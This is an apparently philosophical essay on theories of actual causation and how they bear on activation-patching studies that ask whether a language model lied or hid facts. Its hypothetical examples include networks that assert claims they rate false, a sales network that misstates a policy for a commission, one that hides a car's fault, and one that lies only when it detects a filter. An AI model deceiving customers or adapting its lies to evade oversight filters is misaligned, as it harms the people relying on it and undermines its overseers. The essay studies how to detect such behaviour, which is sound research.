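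To test stability in a network, researchers would start with B, I and A, add other components one at a time, and repeat the tests for actual causes after each addition. A network, unlike a story, has a finite number of parts, so the series must end, but it is far too long to complete. If the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small are under test, the other 141 heads form more than 10⁴² sets that could be held fixed. Researchers have to choose which to try, and if they add only components they already think are relevant, the verdict may seem stable only because they left out a component that would change it.

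### How much detail a variable needs

B has had two values so far, but a network's estimate could take any value between 0 and 1. The proportionality condition requires a cause to be described in just enough detail to account for its effect. The standard example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, which pecks at a scarlet paint chip. "It pecked because the chip was red" seems better than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

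For a network, researchers could patch in estimates of many different strengths and see how often it asserts the claim. These are invented results for two networks:

| Estimate patched in | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network asserts the claim | 2% | 2% | 97% | 97% |
| Second network asserts the claim | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |

B needs only two values in the first network, because estimates on the same side of the middle have the same effect, but a two-valued B would lose useful information in the second. The number of values B needs also depends on which effect researchers study. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, most of the later components responded steadily to the strength of the signal, so an on/off variable would describe them poorly. The same variable might still be enough to predict whether the model finally writes "True" or "False".

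Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality, as Woodward defines it, doesn't favour "red". His definition requires changes in the cause to correspond to changes in the effect. If a variable's only values are "scarlet" and "cyan", the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every change in the variable changes what the pigeon does. This variable therefore meets the definition as well as one whose values are "red" and "not red".

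Experimenters could easily take all their patches from statements that the network rates either 0.01 or 0.99. A two-valued B would then predict the results perfectly, but so would a variable that records the estimate to six decimal places, because the two networks in the table would behave almost identically at those extremes. The experiment would not show whether there is a threshold or where it lies.

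One could reply that a variable must cover every possibility, which "scarlet or cyan" does not. Franklin-Hall answers that this requirement favors variables that are too broad. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain. A variable with the values "red, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these" would then be better still, though no scientist would accept it as an explanation. Asking for relationships that hold under many background conditions does not help either, because one can build all the necessary conditions into the variable.

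The equivalent in a network is a variable that is 1 in every state that leads to the assertion and 0 in every other state. It predicts the assertion perfectly and has no needless detail, but it gives a lie and an honest mistake the same value, which makes it useless for telling them apart. So predictive success alone can't be the standard for choosing how coarse B should be.

In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald defends the condition by requiring variables to be exhaustive and exclusive relative to a range of background possibilities. If the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, "scarlet or cyan" is the right variable because it covers everything that could have happened. If the chip could have been any colour, that variable is ruled out because it omits most of the alternatives. McDonald also holds that things which could occur together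 belong in separate variables. This seems to rule out the overgrown variable too, because someone could feed the pigeon while showing it a red chip.

The defence works, but it means researchers can't determine the right level of detail from their patching results alone. They first have to decide which estimates the network could have had. If its estimate for the claim was bound to be close to 0 or 1, two values are enough for B, regardless of how the network would have behaved at 0.6.

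## Serious possibilities and the choice of alternatives

A causal claim compares what happened with some alternative. The serious possibilities condition restricts a causal model to alternatives worth considering, such as the estimates a network could realistically have had. When researchers overwrite an activation, they must choose the new numbers, and their choice can decide whether the original activation counts as a cause.

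### The Queen and the plants

Some plants die because nobody waters them. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, so his failure to do so seems to be a cause. They would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, yet few people would call her failure a cause. The plants depend on both people in the same way, so the equations don't distinguish the gardener from the Queen, but the serious possibilities condition does. If it isn't a serious possibility that the Queen waters the plants, an apt model can't represent it, and so, as McDonald explains, her failure no longer counts as a cause.

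The condition needs a standard for which possibilities are serious. Blanchard and Schaffer, two philosophers who use it, refer to possibilities that "we are willing to take seriously". McDonald suggests that we don't take the possibility of the Queen watering the plants seriously because it is very unlikely, or because it would be highly unusual. Neither answer gives a single standard, because how likely something is depends on which cases we group it with. For example, watering plants is rarer among monarchs on official business than among people standing in a greenhouse.

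Some philosophers accept that people partly decide what counts as an actual cause, but hold that the underlying dependencies are the same whatever anyone thinks. This view suits neural networks, because the weights determine what a network would do after any given change to its activations, whether or not anyone considers that change a serious possibility.

Dropping the condition altogether would have absurd results. McDonald imagines a car parked in a suburb of Seattle in May 1932. If it had travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and exploded at the right moment to kill the first person with COVID-19, there would have been no pandemic. McDonald calls this wildly remote but consistent with our best physical theories. A model that admitted every physical possibility would therefore make the parked car a direct cause of the pandemic. By the same reasoning, almost everything would be a direct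 cause of almost everything it could physically have affected.

Leaving out too many possibilities can also make a model misleading. Suppose the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. He couldn't have done both, because the greenhouse is unlocked only briefly, at the one time of day when biscuits are available on the far side of the palace. If a model's variable has only the values "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant", the model implies that eating biscuits caused the plant's death. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, finds this misleading, because there is a sense in which the prince could have eaten biscuits while watering the plant. To avoid this result, a model has to include all the serious possibilities as well as exclude the others.

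### One train or two

McDonald uses a railway switch to show that a modeller has to specify what could have happened. Someone throws a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track, and the train arrives at the station. It would also have arrived by the left-hand track, so most people would say that throwing the lever did not cause the arrival.

If there could have been only one train, the two tracks could not both be occupied. Exclusivity and distinctness then require a single variable that represents which track the train takes. The train arrives whatever the value of this variable, so throwing the lever was not a cause of its arrival.

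If there could have been a second train, both tracks could have been occupied at once, and each track needs its own variable. Let S be 1 if the lever sends the train to the right and 0 if it sends it to the left. The equations are

Right = S, Left = 1 − S, Arrival = max(Left, Right).

In the actual case, S, Right and Arrival are 1, and Left is 0. If we hold Left at 0 and set S to 0, both tracks are empty and nothing arrives, so throwing the lever was a cause. There is one train in the story in both models, and the models differ only in whether a second train was possible.

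McDonald calls a specification of what could have varied a *modal profile*, and proposes that causation itself is relative to one. On this view, the lever was a cause relative to a profile in which the number of trains could have varied, but not relative to one in which it couldn't. People may have practical reasons to prefer one profile, for example because it picks out causal relations that hold in many everyday settings. But what caused what relative to a given profile doesn't depend on their preferences.

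Besides the parked car, McDonald has another objection to avoiding the choice by building a single model that covers every possibility. It comes from a paper by Hausman, Stern and Weinberger. A cylinder of gas has a plunger that can be locked in place or left free. When the plunger is locked, its position determines the volume of the gas, which affects the pressure. When it is free, a weight on top determines the pressure, which affects the volume. The dependence between volume and pressure reverses, so one set of equations can't describe both cases.

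A network's own equations don't have this problem, because the same weights apply in every run, but a high-level model of the network might. For example, a network's estimate of whether a target is real might usually shape its plan, but the plan might sometimes shape the estimate, as Järviniemi and colleagues suspected of Mythos 5. The model's causal arrow between the two would then change direction.

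### Every patch picks an alternative

In activation patching, the contrasting input supplies the alternative. Suppose a network asserts a claim that it rates true, and researchers want to know whether it did so because of that estimate. They patch in activations from other claims, with these invented results:

| Claim that supplies the new activations | Does the network still assert the original claim? |
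|---|---|
| One that the network rates false | No |
| One on which the network has no view | Yes |

The network's estimate made a difference compared with disbelief, but not compared with having no view. A developer could truthfully say that the network would not have made the assertion if it had rated the claim false, and a customer could reply, also truthfully, that it would have made the assertion even if it had no view on the claim.

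In the toy model of a lie, both patches set B, the network's estimate, to 0, which might be seen as ambiguous. Giving B three values, for "true", "false" and "no view", would make the effect of each setting definite, but an experimenter would still have to choose whether to compare "true" with "false" or with "no view".

The range of possible replacements also matters, as the range of paint colours did in the pigeon example. An activation can formally take any numerical value, but in practice the activations of each network component stay within a much narrower range.

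Suppose a network asserts a falsehood whenever the contributions of 100 components add up to more than 0, and in this case they add up to 2. One component, which mainly handles punctuation, contributes 0.1, and its contribution always lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If researchers set it to −5, the total falls to −3.1 and the network doesn't assert the falsehood. By the "but for" test, the component's failure to contribute −5 was a cause of the assertion, and so was the same failure by each of the other 99. Each component is in the Queen's position, since it could have prevented the outcome by doing something it never does.

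Researchers rarely insert a value as arbitrary as −5, but zero and mean ablation can also put a network into states it never reaches on its own.

### A state that no input produces

The thirteen-variable network, which computes whether two pairs of objects agree, is small enough to show this exactly. Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's alignment map, the first pair counts as "equal" when the first two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, have the same value. Each unit is 1 for four of the 16 possible inputs and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.25. Mean ablation sets both units to 0.25, so if the map is extended to this state, the pair counts as "equal".

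If the second pair is also equal, the circuit predicts the answer "yes". In the network, the second hidden layer becomes k₁ = 0.5, k₂ = 0, k₃ = 0.5 and k₄ = 0, so the output is

y = 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.005.

Any positive output means "no", so the network behaves as if the first pair were unequal. It does the same when the second pair is unequal. The circuit then predicts "no", but the sum inside the final ReLU is −0.985, so the output is 0 and the answer is "yes".

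No input puts the network into this state. The unit h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger than x₂, and h₂ only when x₂ is larger than x₁, so they can never both be positive. This would be true even if the inputs could be any numbers.

A different map, which assigns "equal" only when h₁ and h₂ are both 0, would have predicted the network's answers correctly. The two maps match on every state that an input can produce, but the new one assigns "unequal" to the ablated state. Whether this counts against the original map depends on whether the ablated state matters. When Geiger and colleagues construct an alignment for patching experiments, they leave the map undefined for any state that no input produces, which in effect builds a serious possibilities condition into the definition. Mean ablation then can't count for or against either map.

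The choice of baseline can reverse a causal conclusion even when everyone agrees on the map. The table shows the results for two inputs when researchers replace h₁ and h₂ together.

| Replacement for h₁ and h₂ | Input (1,0,0,0), originally "no" | Input (0,0,0,0), originally "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: 0 and 0 | yes | yes |
| Mean ablation: 0.25 and 0.25 | no | no |
| Resample ablation: both from one random input | "yes" half the time | "no" half the time |

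According to zero ablation, the two units were a cause of the "no" but not of the "yes". Mean ablation gives the opposite result. Resample ablation suggests they mattered to both, though only for some of the values drawn.

Zero ablation makes the network treat every first pair as equal, so it answers correctly for the eight inputs where that is true. Mean ablation makes it treat every first pair as unequal, so it answers correctly for the other eight. Resample ablation also gives 50 per cent accuracy on average. The three methods therefore give the same estimate of how much the units matter in general, but different results for particular inputs. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would miss these differences, which matter because an accusation of deception concerns particular occasions.

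The result also depends on how the researcher measures the effect. For the input (1,0,0,0), mean ablation lowers the output from 0.01 to 0.005. A researcher who measured the size of the output would report that the ablation removed half of it, while one who recorded only the answer would report no effect.

Zero ablation produces a natural state here only because equal pairs happen to give 0 and 0. Resample ablation reliably produces one only if both units take their values from the same input. If researchers draw the two values separately, one time in sixteen they get h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, a combination that no input produces, although each value is ordinary on its own. The original map again classifies the state as "equal", while the network again behaves as if the pair were unequal.

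### Measuring how unusual a state is

Researchers can list every state that inputs produce in the small network, but they can't do this for a language model because there are too many possible texts. If they find a text that produces a given state, they have shown that the state is reachable, but a failed search doesn't show that it is unreachable.

They also need to decide how close a state must be to a natural one, meaning one that some text produces. The possible texts are countable and the possible patterns of activation are not, so if we ignore rounding, almost every pattern is one that no text produces exactly. Adding even a tiny steering vector will usually produce one of these patterns. Excluding them all would rule out nearly every experiment that does more than copy a whole state, so a useful standard has to measure how far a state is from the nearest natural one.

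Distance alone can be misleading about how the later layers treat a state. In the small network, the mean-ablated values (0.25, 0.25) are closer to (0, 0), the values for an equal pair, than to the nearest values for an unequal pair (0.35 versus 0.79), but the later layers treat them as "unequal".

A large difference can also have no effect on the later layers, as with many of the abnormal states that Grant and colleagues found. Researchers therefore need to measure both how far an unusual state is from natural ones and how the later layers respond to it.

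Researchers can more easily estimate how often a state occurs. They can run the network on a sample of its training data, or on records of its use, and count the cases that come close to the state. The estimate depends on the sample. A state in which a network represents a customer as gullible might be very rare in its training data but common in one company's sales conversations.

Even with perfect counts, someone has to decide how much a rare state matters. Geiger and colleagues build this decision into their general measure of how well a simple model fits a network. The measure requires a way of comparing results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the comparisons. Interchange intervention accuracy uses an average, while other researchers have used the largest discrepancy. A model that predicts 999 of 1,000 equally likely patches correctly scores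 99.9 per cent on average, but fails completely when judged by its largest discrepancy.

Neither summary is more correct than the other. Geiger and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the situation, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful account of a network on some kinds of input but not on others. More patching can show where a model fails, but not which failures we should tolerate.

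### Whether reachability is enough

One could try to avoid such judgements by saying that an alternative is serious if, and only if, some input would put the network into that state, or very close to it. McDonald argues that anyone who thinks causation is independent of human minds needs a standard of seriousness that is independent of them too. This test provides one, except that someone has to choose how close counts as "very close", because the network's weights determine which states the inputs produce.

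The proposal also handles the worst examples so far. If the punctuation component can't contribute −5, its failure to do so isn't a cause of anything. The proposal rules out mean ablation of h₁ and h₂ too. There is good reason to ignore states that no input produces, because training adjusts the later layers only for states that occur. How those layers respond to other states may be an accident unrelated to how the network normally works.

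However, a language model can take any string of characters as input, and somebody might find a string of nonsense that drives the punctuation component to −5. The component's ordinary behaviour would then become a cause of the falsehood, although nothing about the original conversation had changed. Reachability rules out only what a network can't do, so it doesn't solve the problem of the Queen. She could have watered the plants, and we still don't count her failure to do so as a cause.

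A defender could allow only inputs that occur with some minimum frequency in training or ordinary use. This excludes the nonsense string, but it can also exclude the alternative that matters most. Suppose a company trains a network to sell insurance and always tells it that it will earn a commission. The network makes a false claim about a policy, and a customer wants to know whether it would have done so without the commission. The obvious comparison is with the network's state when it has not been promised a commission, but that state almost never occurs. Conversations about the weather may be much more common, but patching in activations from one of them would reveal little about why the network made the claim.

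Requiring reachability, so that researchers may use only states that some input produces, can also be too strict, for the same reason that the prince's biscuits seemed to kill the plant. Suppose one activation tracks the evidence for a claim and another tracks how familiar the claim is, and the two rise and fall together on every possible input. Only familiarity affects what the network asserts. Under the requirement, researchers have to change both activations at once, so evidence will appear to affect the assertion too. To discover that it doesn't, they have to change one activation and hold the other fixed, which creates a state that no input produces.

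Tests for backup components also depend on unnatural combinations of states. When Gong and colleagues ablated three attention heads and froze the backups, they stopped the backups from responding as they normally would. A strict ban on unnatural states would have ruled out this test and could have hidden the original heads' contribution. It is therefore better to treat an unreachable state as a warning than to forbid it. If a result depends on a state that no known input comes close to producing, researchers should check that the later layers still work as usual and repeat the test with other replacement values.

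If several reasonable alternatives lead to the same verdict, nobody needs to decide which is right, but in the insurance case they may lead to different verdicts. The network might drop the false claim when researchers patch in a state with no commission, but keep it when they patch in a state with a smaller one. The company could argue that a smaller commission is the realistic alternative, since it would never run the network without one. The customer could reply that an honest seller would not have made the claim for any commission. They could agree about the result of every patch and still disagree about whether the commission caused the false claim. McDonald's relativism would let them state both verdicts without contradiction, but would not settle which one the accusation of deception requires.

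## Normality and cases with identical equations

People can agree on a causal model's variables, the alternatives it should include and the result of every intervention, and still disagree about what caused what. Philosophers have found pairs of situations that have the same equations and the same actual values, but whose causes most people judge differently. Many theories of actual causation distinguish the situations in such pairs by also ranking states from more to less normal.

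### A fire and a cup of coffee

In a standard example, an assassin plans to poison a victim's coffee but changes her mind. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive.

Let NP be 1 if the assassin leaves the poison out, AN be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. The victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so

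V = max(NP, AN).

This equation has the same form as F = max(L, ML), the equation for the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start. Suppose lightning struck and the arsonist also dropped a match. Every variable in both models is then 1, and the two models give the same results under every intervention.

| Lightning, or no poison | Match, or antidote | Forest | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
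| 1 | 1 | burns | survives |
| 1 | 0 | burns | survives |
| 0 | 1 | burns | survives |
| 0 | 0 | does not burn | dies |

The match counted as a cause of the fire because the fire depends on it when L is held at 0. The victim's survival depends on the antidote in the same way when NP is held at 0, so the antidote counts as a cause too. A rule that uses only the equations and the actual values can't count the match as a cause without also counting the antidote. Recoding the poison variable so that 1 means poison is present would not help, because the equation would look different but the victim would still die only when poisoned without the antidote.

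In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hall (2007) says the most philosophically interesting problem with standard theories of this kind is that they don't distinguish an object's default states from departures from those states. McDonald illustrates Hall's concern with a neighbourhood patrol. If the patrol stops a burglary, it causes a family to sleep peacefully. If nobody attempts a burglary that night, the patrol only protects the family against something that might have happened, and it doesn't cause them to sleep peacefully.

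### A false statement and a silence

The same thing can happen in a network. For example, a network that sells used cars might make a false statement about one car and fail to disclose a fault in another.

- *False statement*: a customer asks whether a car has ever been in an accident. It has, but the network says no. Two components, G and H, were both active, and either would have been enough to produce the false answer.
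- *Failure to disclose*: a car has worn brakes, and the network doesn't mention them. One part of the network prepares warnings about faults, but only when a customer asks about the car's condition, and this customer didn't ask. A later part, the filter, deletes any warning that reaches it. The filter was on.

Let O be 1 if the network makes the false statement, so O = max(G, H). In the other case, let N be 1 if the network prepares no warning, R be 1 if the filter is on, and M be 1 if the reply contains no warning, so M = max(N, R). Patching these variables in every combination gives the following results.

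| G, or N | H, or R | False statement about the accident | Warning about the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | appears | missing |
| 0 | 1 | appears | missing |
| 1 | 0 | appears | missing |
| 0 | 0 | does not appear | appears |

G and H both seem to have caused the false statement. The filter does not seem to have caused the silence about the brakes, because it had nothing to delete. But the patching results are the same in both cases. Repeating the experiment or measuring the effects more precisely would not change that, because interventions on the chosen variables reveal the equations, and the two cases have identical equations.

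The difference matters if the customer accuses the network of hiding the fault. An investigator could truthfully report that the filter determines whether the customer sees a prepared warning. This shows that the network would have concealed a warning, but not that it did so on this occasion. The same distinction arose for the network that had a motive to lie but believed what it said.

### Ranking what could have happened

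Halpern and Hitchcock's remedy is to give every combination of values a rank, where 0 is the most normal and higher numbers are less normal. To show that one event caused another, we have to describe a situation in which the outcome doesn't occur, and they require this situation to be at least as normal as what actually happened. A forest with neither lightning nor a lit match is more normal than one with both, so we may use it to show that the match was a cause. To show that the antidote was a cause, we would need a situation with poison and no antidote. They say that this is less normal than what happened, so the antidote is not a cause.

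The ranking they offer does not quite give that result. It assigns 0 to coffee with nothing added, 1 to coffee with either poison or antidote, and 2 to coffee with both. The actual coffee contained only antidote and the alternative contains only poison, so both rank 1. Since the rule allows ties, the antidote still counts as a cause. The remedy works only if poison alone is less normal than antidote alone. That is easy to defend on moral grounds, but frequencies may not support it, since people probably put antidote in coffee at least as rarely as poison.

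The ranking works better for omissions. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a hospital with 100 doctors, where doctor 1 is assigned to Billy and forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him too. They rank the situations as follows:

| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him (what happened) | 2 |
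| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 3 |

We may consider the case where doctor 1 treats Billy, because rank 1 is lower than rank 2. We may not consider the case where doctor 2 treats him, because rank 3 is higher than rank 2. Therefore, only doctor 1's omission caused Billy to stay ill. The same approach would distinguish the gardener's omission from the Queen's.

Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that this gives the modeller a lot of freedom. Someone who wants to deny a causal claim can always rank what actually happened as more normal than every situation that would support the claim. But the ranking only restricts which situations we may use, so it can remove a single event from the list of causes but can't add one. If patching and the equations show that a component was not a cause under any permitted setting, no normality ranking can make it a cause within the same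 model.

### What data could and could not settle

Halpern and Hitchcock include several kinds of norm under normality, and cite experiments in which these affect people's causal judgements.

- *Statistical*: what happens most often. People who read about a man's car accident considered different alternatives depending on whether he had left work at his usual time.
- *Prototypical*: what is typical of a kind of thing.
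- *Conventional*: what the rules of an institution allow. In one story, a department let its administrative assistants take pens but not its professors. When both took pens, people were more likely to name the professor as a cause of what followed.
- *Moral*: what people ought to do. People with different views on abortion made different judgements about what caused a miscarriage.
- *Proper functioning*: how a heart or a spark plug is supposed to work.

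For a network, training data and usage logs are most useful for the statistical sense of normality. Researchers can count how often the network prepares a warning, or how often the filter is on, though they must still choose which conversations to count. They could estimate what is prototypical by asking people to rate examples, or by measuring how close a state is to the average for its kind. For conventions, logs show which rules people follow in practice, but a company's written policy is better evidence of its rules. Training data may also contain many opinions about whether sellers should disclose faults. Researchers could count these to learn what people think is right, but those opinions may be mistaken.

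Even perfect estimates would not settle which kind of normality to use. Suppose the network stays silent in 95 of every 100 conversations about cars with a fault, and the law requires disclosure. A customer buys a faulty car believing it is sound, and asks whether the network's silence caused that belief. If we rank by frequency, disclosure is less normal than silence, so we can't use it as the alternative, and the silence was not a cause. If we rank by law, disclosure is more normal, so we can use it as the alternative, and the silence was a cause. On the frequency ranking, a network that conceals faults often enough no longer causes any false beliefs by concealing them. That seems a good reason not to use frequencies in this case, but it rests on fairness and responsibility, which we can't measure from logs.

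The law sometimes sets the norm in advance. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a seat belt that fails to meet the legal standard can count as a cause of a death. If a belt that meets the standard breaks under extreme force, people blame the circumstances of the accident instead. A regulator could similarly specify what a network that sells cars must disclose. Investigators could then check whether the network had met that standard, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

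Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that a ranking may not describe how people judge. In one of his examples, a train is sent at random down a blocked line, and engineers clear the block just in time by activating a safety system. Their action caused the train to arrive. If they activated the system every day as a precaution, activating it would be normal and failing to activate it would be abnormal. The ranking would then imply that their action was no longer a cause, though most people would presumably still say that it was.

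The coffee example has the same problem. If the bodyguard adds an antidote every morning, a ranking by frequency correctly implies that it did nothing on a morning without poison. But on a morning with poison, leaving out the antidote would again be less normal than what happened, so the ranking wrongly implies that the antidote didn't cause the victim to survive.

Defenders of rankings can reply that some other kind of normality matters in these cases. Nappo objects that they can almost always find a kind that gives the answer they want, and so can "reverse-engineer" the ranking from the judgement it was supposed to predict. This would be especially damaging in a dispute over deception, because the developer and the customer could each choose a ranking after seeing the patching results.

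### Doing without a ranking

Blanchard and Schaffer reject such rankings in *Cause without Default* (2017). Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, sets out three objections they raise:

- Rankings are unnecessary, because a pair with identical equations shows that at least one of the models is not apt.
- Rankings are unclear, because they draw on several standards that may conflict. This gives a theorist "leeway to hand-write the result she wants".
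- Rankings are psychologically implausible. People do pay more attention to those who break norms, but this is a bias that interferes with their use of a concept of causation that doesn't itself involve norms.

They would instead tighten the conditions for a model to be apt. They use the serious possibilities condition to keep the Queen out of the model of the dead plants, and they would expand the model of the coffee to include more of what happens between the poison and the survival.

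Fischer replies that deciding which possibilities are serious probably depends on similar ideas about normality. Someone who believes that watering the plants is the Queen's job and not the gardener's would build a model that contains only the Queen. Their odd view would then affect the choice of variables as well as the verdict. If such views have to be part of the analysis, Fischer prefers to put them in a separate ranking, at least in some disputes. The two sides could then share one causal model and see whether they disagree about the facts or about what is normal. This suits the dispute over the cars, because the developer and the customer could agree on the patching results and argue openly about the standard of disclosure.

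Fischer's reply is weaker against Blanchard and Schaffer's treatment of the coffee, which adds a variable instead of excluding a possibility. They require a model to represent enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. McDonald finds this too vague, because it doesn't specify which structure is essential, and would instead require a model to include partial mediators. An event counts if it would be a partial mediator once added to the model, provided that the larger model would still be accurate.

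In the coffee example, the missing event is the neutralising of the poison. Let Z be 1 if this happens. The equations become

Z = min(1 − NP, AN) and V = max(NP, Z).

Z is a partial mediator because the poison affects the victim directly and also determines whether there is anything to neutralise. There was no poison, so Z was actually 0. To make the victim's survival depend on the antidote, we have to add poison, but the antidote then neutralises it and Z becomes 1. The antidote therefore does not count as a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw does not. The fire case needs no variable like Z, because lightning and the match each start the fire without affecting what the other does. The larger model distinguishes the two cases without using a ranking.

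McDonald also has a reason for the requirement that doesn't depend on this example. Rules for identifying actual causes hold some events fixed while others change, and nobody can hold fixed an event that the model leaves out. The requirement is also less demanding than it may seem. A cue ball sinks another ball only if nothing blocks it, but a model of the shot doesn't need a variable for blocking. If there is no obstacle on the table, hitting the cue ball makes no difference to whether something blocks it, so blocking is not a mediator. Blocking becomes a mediator only if the model represents the possibility of an obstacle.

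### Searching a network for the missing mediator

McDonald admits that it can be hard to know whether a model has left out a partial mediator. We can look for an obvious one and check whether the model fits our intuitions about the case, but an independent test would be better. Researchers can run one in a network.

To investigate the silence about the brakes, they could first patch N to 0, so that the network prepares a warning, and record which later activations change. They could then repeat the patched run, holding a few of those activations at a time at their original values, and check whether the warning reaches the customer. Suppose this leads them to the step where the filter deletes the warning. Let K be 1 if the filter deletes a warning, so that K = min(R, 1 − N) and M = max(N, K). In the original run there was no warning to delete, so K was 0.

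| Run | False statement about the accident | Warning about the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | appears | missing |
| G, or N, set to 0 | appears | missing |
| The same, with H held at 1, or K held at 0 | appears | appears |

The last run separates the cases that the earlier patches could not. H was producing the false statement all along, whereas the filter began to delete something only after the researchers changed N. Researchers can detect this difference between a duplicate and a backup without deciding what is normal. If McDonald is right, then for pairs like this one, experiments can answer a question that seemed to need a judgement about normality.

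The search would be harder in a real language model. If two components each delete the warning, holding either one at its original value leaves the warning missing, so researchers would have to hold both at once. Another problem is that McDonald's definition counts any dependence of one variable on another, however weak. Taken literally, it would require a model to include a large part of the network, because later components in a language model read a running total to which all the earlier ones have contributed. A change in one component therefore usually affects many others at least slightly, and many of these slightly affect the output. Researchers would have to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

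McDonald doesn't intend the requirement to solve the problem of the Queen. The customer would have known about the brakes if the network had mentioned them, but also if the previous owner, a passing mechanic or some other company's network had. Researchers can't determine whose silence counts as a cause just by finding mediators, so they would still need a standard for serious possibilities or a ranking.

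Including mediators and ranking by normality can also lead to different conclusions. In the larger model of the coffee, if we hold Z at its actual value of 0 and add poison, the victim dies, so the assassin's decision not to use the poison was a cause of the victim's survival. Under a ranking that treats poisoning as abnormal, her decision was not a cause. The two approaches agree about the bodyguard, but the equations can't show which is right about the assassin.

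In another of McDonald's examples, a bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into a king's coffee. An assassin is obliged to poison the coffee but doesn't want to kill the king, and adds the poison only because she has seen the antidote. The king survives. A simple model of this story has the same equations as a model of one in which Suzy throws and breaks a window, and Billy would have thrown if she hadn't. Adding a mediating variable for the neutralising of the poison makes the equations different, but the antidote still counts as a cause of the king's survival. Many philosophers think that it shouldn't, because the antidote only removed a danger it had created.

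A network could behave like the assassin if it wrote a false claim only when it detected a filter that would remove it. The customer would get an honest reply with or without the filter. But if the false claim is held fixed, removing the filter would let the claim reach the customer, so the filter counts as a cause of the honest reply. McDonald is inclined to accept the corresponding verdict about the antidote, and suggests that we resist it because we don't want to give the bodyguard credit. Those who still reject it have a reason to keep a ranking, as McDonald acknowledges. Patching could show how the network and the filter affect each other, but both sides already agree about that.
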